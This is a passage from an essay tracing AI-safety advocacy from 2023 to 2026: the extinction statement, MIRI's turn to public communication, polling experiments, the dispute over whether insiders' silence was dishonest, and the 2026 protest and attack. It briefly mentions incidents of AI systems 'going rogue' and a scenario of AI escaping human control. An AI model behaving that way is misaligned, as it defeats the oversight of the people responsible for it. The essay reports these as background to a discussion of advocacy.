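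Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. According to Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

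For ten years MIRI had believed that ordinary people could not follow the argument in one sitting. Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that friends had been telling people outside the industry about AI risk, and that the typical reaction was "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of talking to the industry.

Some effective altruists were appalled by the article. One strongly disagreed with showing it to anyone outside rationalist and effective altruist circles, though it had appeared in *TIME*, which has a print readership of 1.6 million. Another had already sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everybody, but thought it made sense to slow down if experts took the possibility seriously. Another friend found the danger intuitive but the article overwrought. Four people is a small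 sample, but few in the community had tried even a test of this size.

The proposal for airstrikes drew the most criticism. Critics said that someone whose estimate of the danger was far above most experts' should not recommend risking a nuclear war because of it. Defenders replied that a treaty needs enforcement, and that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so those strikes are weak evidence that bombing a data centre in China, which has them, would not start a war.

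On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The community had meant its papers and workshops to win over people like him, but he changed his mind mostly because of what he saw Google and OpenAI build.

Hinton's departure also raised a doubt about the "inside game". One of the most famous people in the field had kept quiet because of his job at a leading company, just when his opinion would have had the most influence. He had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned. He insisted, however, that Google had behaved responsibly.

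The last of the warnings was a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May that leading scientists had endorsed it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signers. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

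Researchers had long believed that they would lose respect if they talked about extinction. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said it aimed, among other things, to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts were worried. If researchers are privately worried but each expects the others to laugh, none of them will speak, and each will take the silence as proof that the others are not worried. A public list of names ends this, because everyone can see who else is on it. The one-line statement appeared in newspapers around the world, a year after the centre's Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues had met hostility on LessWrong for collecting one-line arguments about AI safety.

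The statement did not show that most researchers agreed with it, and the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey later that year was no higher than in 2022. It also contained no specific requests to AI companies, which probably made it easier for their chief executives to sign.

### MIRI changes course

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained why it was changing its strategy. Until then, MIRI had mostly spent its time on alignment research and on outreach to "technical audiences", meaning people who might do such research themselves. Policy and public communication would now probably come before research. He gave three reasons, all from the previous year or so:

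- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected. This made it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few new ideas.
- The public and officials were more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected, and their responses were "pretty reasonable". Bourgon cited the reception of Yudkowsky's *TIME* article and of an interview he gave to the podcast Bankless in February.
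- The Overton window had shifted, even among AI researchers. The public statements by Hinton and Bengio seemed "pivotal" to this.

In December 2023, Bourgon was one of 16 people whom senators invited to a forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking them for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. MIRI would not have predicted so much interest at the start of that year.

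MIRI's loss of faith in research also played a part. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then. But it spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views, mostly for people who already knew the subject. Loss of faith in research was therefore not enough to make MIRI turn to the public, and the reception of its warnings in 2023 seems to have been the deciding factor.

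That reception was weak evidence. Page views showed only that people were curious, and MIRI published no survey of what readers thought of the *TIME* article. The reception also did not show that MIRI had been wrong about the public in 2013, when people had never used anything like ChatGPT. But MIRI did not need much optimism to make its decision. Bourgon wrote that the new efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, which left little time to persuade academics one by one.

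Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote to the same announcement. She accepted that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI would later contribute more through research, especially technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She believed that well-grounded technical arguments for scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. She also expected influencing the companies and building an academic consensus to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

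Thiergart's doubts about regulation seem justified in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI about a year later. Her alternative has not obviously worked better. The companies whose decision-makers she hoped to influence have kept building more powerful systems, and academics still disagree widely about the risk.

### Blunt on purpose

In May 2024 MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. MIRI aimed to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Until they were ready to do that, MIRI wanted them to prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decided to. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it.

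Despite this language, MIRI's main audience was officials and their staff. It also wanted to reach the advisers those officials trusted, particularly those with experience in national security. The general public mattered mainly as a way to influence governments, since elected politicians want to please voters. MIRI meant to keep talking to technical people too, partly because they were best placed to catch its mistakes.

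Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save MIRI's credibility for when it was needed. She rejected this advice for three reasons. First, many other organisations were already taking that approach, and she said many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. Second, she thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when they were being manipulated. Third, she believed people would accept a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown only if they understood the whole danger. This third reason does not apply to someone who only wants companies to test their systems before release, because a senator could support that without believing that everyone will die.

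MIRI planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for those who wanted more. The book became Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI left protests to others, and it did not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because there were already too many demands on his time and it wanted other spokespeople. Its main difficulty was hiring. Duleba had concluded that it was easier to teach a good writer about AI risk than to teach good writing to someone who already shared MIRI's view, which was the kind of person the community had spent two decades recruiting.

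She also addressed people who had long known about AI risk and had "largely kept silent" or discussed it only with other insiders. She asked them to try talking to their friends and families, and to tell MIRI what happened.

### Experiments on the message

The Existential Risk Observatory had already started to test how ordinary people react. In *Paper Summary*, Otto (2023) describes an experiment that his colleague Alexia Georgiadis ran on Americans and Dutch people. Before and after reading one article or watching one video about AI risk, each participant listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century, and estimated the chance that AI would do it. Georgiadis counted a participant's awareness as higher if AI entered the list or moved up it.

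| | December 2022 | April 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 500 Americans and Dutch people | 350 Americans |
| Articles and videos tested | 10 | 7 |
| Share whose awareness rose | 26% to 64%, depending on the item | About 30% to 52%, depending on the item |
| Rise in the mean estimate of the chance of extinction from AI | 6.8 points overall, from 13.5% to 20.3% | About 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |

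These are large effects for one article, but the design probably exaggerates them. The study had no control group that read about something else. Someone who reads that AI might kill everybody and then sees the same question again can guess what answer the researchers expect. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and a reader pointed out that its American users are unusually liberal and educated. Nobody checked whether the effects lasted, though Otto cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

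Each item also had only 50 readers or viewers. If 40% of them became more aware, the true figure for that item could easily be 14 points higher or lower, so most of the rankings between items are unreliable.

One finding by Georgiadis still bears on the old arguments for silence. People who became more aware of the danger were no more likely to want the military involved in developing AI. If warnings mainly drew attention to AI's power, some of these people should have wanted their own army to have it first. The finding is somewhat reassuring about voters, but the theory of attention hazards was mostly about ministers and generals, whom she did not test.

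Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, one of the April 2023 items, raised readers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item. A second *TIME* article, by Otto Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. The Existential Risk Observatory thought that trust in the outlet explained much of the variation, since Fox News did worst on most measures, but this cannot explain the difference between the two *TIME* articles. The result suggests that a blunt warning can alarm ordinary readers without putting them off the subject. It does not show whether they trusted Yudkowsky or would have supported the airstrikes he proposed.

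A master's student at Oxford later ran a bigger experiment, with 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message contributed most to people seeing AI as risky. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. Campaigners who say that everyone will die and that nothing is likely to prevent it are therefore probably leaving out the part of the message that would do more to win support for regulation.

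### What people believe and how much they care

The public agreed with the warnings more readily than the community had expected. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Pollsters in several countries, including the United States, Britain and France, asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement, using its original wording. Between 40% and 56% agreed, and fewer than 13% disagreed.

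But people can agree with a pollster without having thought about the question before. The Existential Risk Observatory sets a harder test with an open question about extinction that doesn't mention AI. In December 2022, 7% of its American participants named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. The figure was 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. The latest survey, in the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, dates from 2026.

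With about 300 people in each survey, chance could move a figure by three to five points. The rise between 2023 and 2024 may therefore be chance, but the rise from 7% to 34% is far too large for that. The Observatory does not consider the 34% figure very meaningful, because some participants did not take the questions seriously. Regular users of a survey website may also hear more about AI than other people. The upward trend is more believable than the 34% figure, because the method stayed the same.

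General unease about AI did not grow in the same way. Pew found that a majority of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and the share was about the same in 2025. The two trends are compatible because most of that unease is about other things, as Seismic's poll showed.

Few people have acted on the concern they express. FLI's 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing takes only a minute, and the statement has 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter.

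Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect human extinction to their own lives. The summary of the paper on the Centre for Future Generations' website adds that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as job loss. Focusing on these harms may well be the way to draw large protests, but it also raises Rohin Shah's objection again, because people who fear for their jobs may be satisfied with retraining schemes and unemployment pay, which would do nothing about extinction.

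An open letter to the effective altruism and AI safety communities, published in mid-2025, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the polls. It argued that most people were worried but had not heard much about AI, so scientists and other credible people could still mobilise them. The letter criticised both communities for remaining lukewarm or hostile towards calls to slow AI down, and answered the usual objections. It argued that the benefits of AI would still be there in 20 or 30 years, and that safety researchers did need advanced systems to study but could not keep up with the current pace. It added that rivals had escaped a race before, as when the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba and the United States took its own out of Turkey.

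The missiles are a poor example for an advocate of public pressure, since President Kennedy kept the agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey secret from the American public. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests would have been a better example, because it followed years of public alarm about fallout.

### Crying wolf

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, shared the concern about AI risk but objected to the new publicity. Soon after the extinction statement, he wrote that the community's outreach might have been "too successful too soon". The public was hearing that the danger was urgent, but he thought dangerous AI was probably further off, perhaps 20 or 30 years. He could not rule out its arriving within ten.

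He asked readers to imagine that by 2028 AI has brought many benefits and some of the ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers warned about, but nothing close to extinction. In this scenario, the alarm of 2023 looks silly, and politicians who took it seriously are embarrassed. The truly dangerous period is just beginning, but nobody wants to listen to another warning.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not conclude that the community should have kept quiet. He wanted its members to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come, and that preparing for it would take a long time in any case. He advised them not to gloat, since they might lose the public debate again within five years. He also advised them to work with AI ethics researchers on shared aims such as independent testing, and warned that most AI researchers probably still disagreed with the community.

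One reader replied that AI would keep impressing people even if transformative systems were decades away, so nobody in 2033 would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this plausible, even likely. Another reader argued that if AI kept improving and people found it useful and apparently harmless, each impressive new product would look like further proof that the worriers were wrong.

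A commenter on MIRI's announcement described another way MIRI could lose credibility. If it told everyone that alignment was extremely hard, and companies then seemed to make progress on it, the public might stop listening to MIRI about anything. Others answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people ought to trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. That is fair if the progress is real, but the commenter was also worried about progress that only looked real, which most people would be unable to distinguish from real progress.

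So far the public has not turned against the warnings. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, more Americans than ever before mention AI as a cause of extinction. The Observatory suspects that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a summer of much-publicised incidents in which AI systems went rogue. The hostility has come from politicians and the industry. Governments had already turned from safety towards competition by August 2025, when David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared somebody would. But officials would have wanted to compete with China even without warnings about extinction. The backlash Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined would come in 2028, two years from now, and only if AI looks fairly harmless by then.

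## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over whether silence was a mistake

By 2024 hardly anyone in the AI safety community argued openly that the public should hear nothing about AI risk. People disagreed instead about whether the silence before ChatGPT had been a mistake. Some called it a costly one, and a few called the silence dishonest. Others thought the quiet work of those years had made the breakthrough of 2023 possible, or that silence had made sense until AI became famous. Some also thought many speakers should still be cautious.

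### The charge of dishonesty

The harshest criticism came in October 2023 from *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, by Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, and Gabriel "Gabe" Alfour, the company's co-founder. They had been talking to colleagues, investors and politicians about halting AGI development, and many told them that a halt would be wonderful but was not going to happen. These people asked for something achievable instead, and kept quiet about what they really wanted in case others stopped taking them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying. By their definition, people lie if they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the motive.

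Their complaint was partly practical. AI companies had begun to adopt responsible scaling policies, which are promises to test their systems and add safeguards or stop if the systems become too dangerous. Many safety researchers praised these policies. When Leahy and Gabe asked for a halt, people told them most of the community disagreed, but the two men believed many of its members privately wanted a halt too. They accused Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had helped develop the policies, of "the loudest silence".

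Christiano answered that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult.

Another commenter found a bigger flaw in the charge. It assumes that anyone who puts the danger above 10% must want all progress towards AGI to stop now. This commenter put the chance of doom at roughly 35%, but thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could reduce it to under 5%. Someone who believes this can campaign for those policies without hiding anything. AI Impacts' latest survey suggests that AI researchers in general are also more willing to put the danger at 10% than to ask for slower progress.

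The charge is stronger when somebody avoids a direct question. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a senator asked three witnesses about "apocalyptic" risks from AI and when to worry about them. The first two played the risks down. The third, Jason Matheny, who had once worked at FHI, said he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question. Some LessWrong readers thought he must have been much more worried than his answer suggested and called it misleading. Another watched the recording and concluded that the senator had ended up asking about timing, and that Matheny had answered that question. Leahy and Gabe's definition will be hard to enforce if people can't agree whether a witness misled anybody even when they have a recording.

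Eli Tyre, who had interviewed people in policy jobs while assessing a grant, described a more common habit. These people would promote regulation by warning that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. They believed this but left out other beliefs that sounded too extreme. Every statement was true, yet an official could leave the meeting thinking that a rule about biological weapons would solve the problem. Careful insiders thus risked winning support for the wrong remedy, a danger Rohin Shah had seen in bad arguments.

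*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, reports that several readers objected that lies of omission are not lies. One pointed out that witnesses in court swear to tell "the whole truth", which would be unnecessary if telling the truth already included it. That may settle what the word means, but it doesn't help the official. OliviaJ took a more persuasive middle position in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. She agreed that people who state only part of what they believe make honesty harder for everyone else, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was misplaced. She used to make a very similar complaint, and became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington.

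The accusers also faced questions about concealment. That month a campaign called ControlAI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London with a screen that showed Christiano giving a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover. The campaign's website listed no names. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano, asked Leahy and Alfour to disclose any connection, and Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, was soon listed on the website as director. One reader defended anonymous campaigning because it can protect people from unfair retaliation. That is reasonable, but policy advisers who say nothing about extinction may also be trying to avoid retaliation.

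### What silence cost

Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that the lack of public advocacy was a mistake, but did not call it a lie. She had previously worked on animal welfare, where some groups cooperate with meat companies while others campaign against them. For example, the Good Food Institute welcomed Tyson Foods' investment in meat grown without slaughter, while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Elmore thought that radical groups made moderate ones more welcome, and that AI safety had only the moderates. She also thought outside pressure would strengthen the moderates' position, because researchers who had to ask AI companies for permission to test their systems might find the companies begging for a test if the public demanded one.

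She also predicted that if the community carried on as before, AI companies would control what the public heard, much of the influence the community hoped to gain by cooperating with them would never materialise, and people would grow so used to AI that they became less willing to pause it.

The last of these predictions looks wrong so far. Transformer cites a recent NBC News poll in which AI had lower net favorability among American voters than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. People have evidently become used to AI, but the companies have not persuaded them to like it. Elmore could answer that her prediction assumed no public advocacy, and there has been some, but the protests were far too small to explain national opinion.

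Her prediction about influence has held up better. Safety researchers got jobs at the leading companies, but the companies kept racing. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

The advocates' evidence comes almost entirely from after ChatGPT's release, and the best of it is about what happened when they spoke to officials. It doesn't measure how much harm the earlier silence did, because that would require knowing what a campaign in, say, 2018 would have achieved.

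### Speaking to officials

In May and June 2023 Akash Wasil, who was working for the Center for AI Safety, held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI with the staff of members of Congress. He described them in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue by Orpheus (Wasil) and hath. He had almost no policy experience and got the meetings by sending a mass email.

Wasil had expected more scepticism about extinction risk. Most staffers had no firm opinion and were grateful that someone would explain what a language model was or how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Some said they were already quite worried about something like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. But many were glad that somebody else was thinking about extinction and did not expect their own member of Congress to do anything about it. About one office in ten was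 considering its own legislation or a central role in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with a bill.

Wasil was careful about how much to infer from this, because staffers are polite and none was going to tell him he had wasted their time. A commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* added that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen. Wasil gave more weight to those who sent him draft work or introduced him to colleagues, including two who introduced him to members of Congress. People whose meetings go badly are also less likely to publish an account of them.

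In his meetings with officials in the summer of 2023, Wasil usually spoke of "global security risks" and mentioned loss of control as one item in a longer list. He later thought he should have emphasised loss of control more. His experience shows that officials would listen to a stranger talk about AI, but it is weaker evidence of how they would have reacted to a stranger who said that everyone might die.

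His colleagues' reactions reveal more about the quiet norm. Before he went, he consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never talked to congressional staff. Most thought the idea was important and neglected but confusing. Several encouraged him, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to go. He found the culture in Washington "overly protectionistic" towards new efforts, and was surprised by how strongly it discouraged him and his peers from saying what they really thought. He accepted that clumsy newcomers could do damage, but wanted experienced people to give them specific advice instead of general discouragement.

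ControlAI later took a blunter message to British politicians. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had put their names to its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their named support is firmer evidence than a friendly meeting, but a politician can want rules for powerful AI without believing that it may cause extinction. ControlAI also had much more reason to publicise its supporters than to describe the people it failed to persuade.

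Volunteers have begun to do the same work. At a 2026 conference, PauseAI, the protest group whose American branch Elmore founded, trained its members to lobby Congress. The members asked for a treaty with China to halt the most advanced AI, public statements about extinction, and support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, the meetings seemed to go in the right direction but were "hard to evaluate".

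### Soares and the case for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI made the fullest argument for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), written a few months before he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who treats extinction as an obvious and serious problem is more likely to get a serious answer than someone who seems embarrassed to mention it.

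Soares described a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares could not name the official, so nobody else can check the story, but it shows how caution can defeat its own purpose. The guests were trying to seem reasonable to someone who was more alarmed than they admitted to being.

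Soares used "courage" to mean stating one's concern plainly, not being rude or overconfident. He considered it courageous to say that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and that humanity shouldn't be running it, but cowardly for someone who mainly fears superintelligence to say "we can all agree" that terrorists should not get biological weapons. By this standard, even the head of an AI company could speak courageously by admitting that ideally every such company, including their own, would shut down.

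Soares had already argued about this with a friend who helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that an even milder version might have become law, while Soares thought it had been too timid. He pointed to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, who talked about regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry, and asked why people who really thought everyone might die would propose annual reports.

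Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both explanations. His description also makes the bill sound milder than it was. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and it would have allowed the state to sue them. Companies had a reason to fight those provisions no matter how clearly anyone explained the danger.

A remark by Vance in 2025 was just as ambiguous. After he read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control, an interviewer asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Soares was encouraged that the vice-president was engaging with the real problem, but some of Soares's friends thought Vance was determined to race. If they were right, Vance had understood the warning and concluded that America should race,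 as people who worried about attention hazards had feared.

### How people received the book

Soares thought the advance praise for the book was better evidence, and he reported the refusals as well as the endorsements. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven people in national security. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Almost everyone they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, at least called the subject important, and most endorsed the book. They also emailed celebrities without an introduction, but few replied. Most people who worked in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would do so publicly.

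Five out of seven is impressive for a book with that title, and the SB 1047 drafter said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of what people in Washington would accept. The result shows that bluntness did not put these readers off, but it can't show that bluntness was the reason for the praise, because nobody sent a milder book to another seven people. Officials and AI researchers, whose support would have been most useful, were the least willing to be quoted. Soares also had a reason to sound hopeful, because he was asking his readers for advance orders.

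The book came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Reviews were sharply divided, and some critics shared the authors' concern but not their near-certainty. Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and neighbours would take extinction seriously by the end of the year. In most places they did not, although more people heard the argument than ever before. One person moved by a blunt message was John Sherman, a television producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. He now runs an organisation that explains AI risk to ordinary people.

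### Whether the groundwork made 2023 possible

Defenders of the earlier strategy think campaigners like Leahy benefited from it more than they admit. One commenter told Leahy and Gabe that the safety community, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, had made their job far easier. Campaigners constantly quote the heads of these companies on the danger of AI. The commenter argued that without the community's influence, the leading companies might have been Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia, whose bosses might have dismissed AI risk as science fiction.

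Someone replied that company leaders and famous scientists became worried when they saw what AI could do, so they would have worried at the same stage anyway. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's accounts support this reply, since both said that progress in AI had changed their minds. It fits the company leaders less well, because Sam Altman and Shane Legg were talking about the danger long before they had a system impressive enough to frighten them.

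The best example of useful groundwork is the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023. It needed an organisation that could approach hundreds of scientists and executives, and the Center for AI Safety existed because the community had funded and staffed it. Wasil helped draft the statement but expected little from it, since the pause letter had already come out. After it was published, he used it to introduce the subject to congressional staff, and he later guessed that his work on it had mattered over 100 times more than many other things he had done.

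The groundwork also included the AI companies, which insiders were unhappy about. Five of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because ChatGPT had made the world pay attention. On that view, the community contributed a great deal to the public conversation of 2023, but mainly because some of its members had helped to build the technology it feared.

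The research institutes, funding and contacts that defenders of the norm cite were useful in 2023, but the community could have built all of them without discouraging anyone from talking to the public. To justify the discouragement, defenders would have to show that the community would have lost the scientists' trust if publicity had come earlier. They may be right, but even the celebrity warnings of 2014 and 2015 do not seem to have had that effect.

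### Whether silence was right for its time

A more modest defence is that silence suited a period when AI risk sounded absurd. Elmore accepted much of this, writing that quiet work had been the only kind with any prospects until AI risk became respectable in 2023. Soares's friend made a similar point about SB 1047, saying that the success of courage in 2025 did not prove it would have worked in 2023. Soares himself told Yudkowsky that the time was right for a book only after he noticed in private meetings that officials were responding.

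This defence works for some of the old reasons for silence but not others. Once companies were advertising AGI, there was much less reason to fear drawing governments' attention to it. But a PauseAI organiser interviewed by the podcaster Jacob Haimes remembered a different rationale, that the subject was too complicated for ordinary people, who would misunderstand it or drag the effort off course. ChatGPT made AI familiar but did not make alignment any simpler, so anyone who had kept quiet for that reason had nearly as much reason to do so in 2024.

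Some of the silence had become a habit, or a condition of keeping influential friends. If the norm had been purely a response to AI's obscurity, people should have abandoned it quickly in the spring of 2023. Many did, including MIRI's leaders. But Wasil still met strong discouragement in Washington that summer, when staffers were eager to talk, and Soares was still complaining about timid colleagues two years later.

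Nobody tried a blunt public campaign on any significant scale before ChatGPT, so it is a guess to say either that one could not have worked or that the community missed a chance.

### Who still prefers caution

Six of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* agreed that the community communicated badly, but they disagreed about tone. David Krueger thought people were too scared of phrases like "AI might take over", which are clear and get attention. Ben Cottier wanted more empathy towards opponents and more compromise, because nothing gets done once an issue is polarised. Evan Hubinger thought Conjecture had done outreach badly by opposing sensible proposals, such as responsible scaling policies, for not going far enough. Three interviewees thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported it.

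Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, came closest to saying that quietness itself was the problem. The community raised money, sought influence in companies and governments, and kept secrets, and he argued that outsiders couldn't easily tell this from an ordinary pursuit of power, whatever the motives. He thought the community should earn legitimacy by being open and informing the public in terms people could follow.

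Some readers of Soares's essay agreed with speaking plainly but objected to how he recommended it. One warned against treating a belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't find it obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and feel less free to object. This reader tried to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the idea that AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he was not asking anyone to feign certainty. Another reader pointed out that people can speak with conviction about a milder claim, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it.

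Many people can speak cautiously without being the cowards these criticisms describe. A civil servant who thinks the risk is 5% has no duty to sound like Yudkowsky. People with alarming beliefs can also work for small reforms, as long as they answer honestly when asked what they think. Wasil, who wanted more directness, still expected that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

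Anton Leicht also prefers quiet work, but he worries less about sounding strange than about what a popular movement would end up asking for. Restrictions on data centres and rules to protect children can attract public support, but they aren't necessarily good policy, and he expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints to drop the issue of extinction. He concedes that there is a huge gap between people who think they are on the inside and everybody else, and told Transformer, "I don't have a solution to it."

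Leicht's opponents answer that the argument about extinction is not winning on its own. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks protests about jobs, surveillance and children can put pressure on the same companies, and that the people already harmed by AI will fight hardest. Leicht's objection still matters, because a company could settle a dispute about jobs or a data centre and go on building superintelligence. But he needs to explain how a few experts will restrain companies with far more money and lobbyists.

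### The protest and the attack of 2026

In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. Soares and Elmore spoke. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, in a city famous for protest. The protesters' demands were hedged. For instance, they wanted chief executives to promise to pause if everyone else did.

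Early on 10 April someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in the same city. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his bag listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI. People in AI safety condemned the attack at once, but many others on social media cheered it. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at the house, who reportedly had no connection with the first suspect.

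Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. A frightened person who sees no lawful way to make a difference may look for an unlawful one. Climate change gives this argument some support, since decades of dire warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

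The suspect's history fits the theory less well. He had reportedly posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which organises lawful protests and condemned the attack unequivocally. So he knew of a peaceful group that shared his fear. A larger movement might have given him more hope of success, or it might have frightened more people like him, and one case isn't enough to tell which. Online approval of the attack is poor evidence of a failure particular to AI safety, because many people had also celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024.

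Defenders of the quiet norm could reasonably see the attack as a harmful result of telling the public that it may be about to die. The community's institutions had already become nervous about such language. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips from a podcast emerged. Transformer reports that he had said people should respond to the AI race by marching on the companies' offices and setting fire to them. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. But people can be blunt about the danger without talking about arson, and a careful speaker could meet Soares's definition of courage while saying whatever they wanted about peaceful means.

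Other advocates are trying to turn alarm into organisation through people who already have an audience. Akshyae Singh, who complains that the field does little without concrete proof that an effort will work, co-founded an eight-week programme that teaches video-makers to explain AI risk on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. One of its fellows, Michaël Trazzi, organised the March protest.
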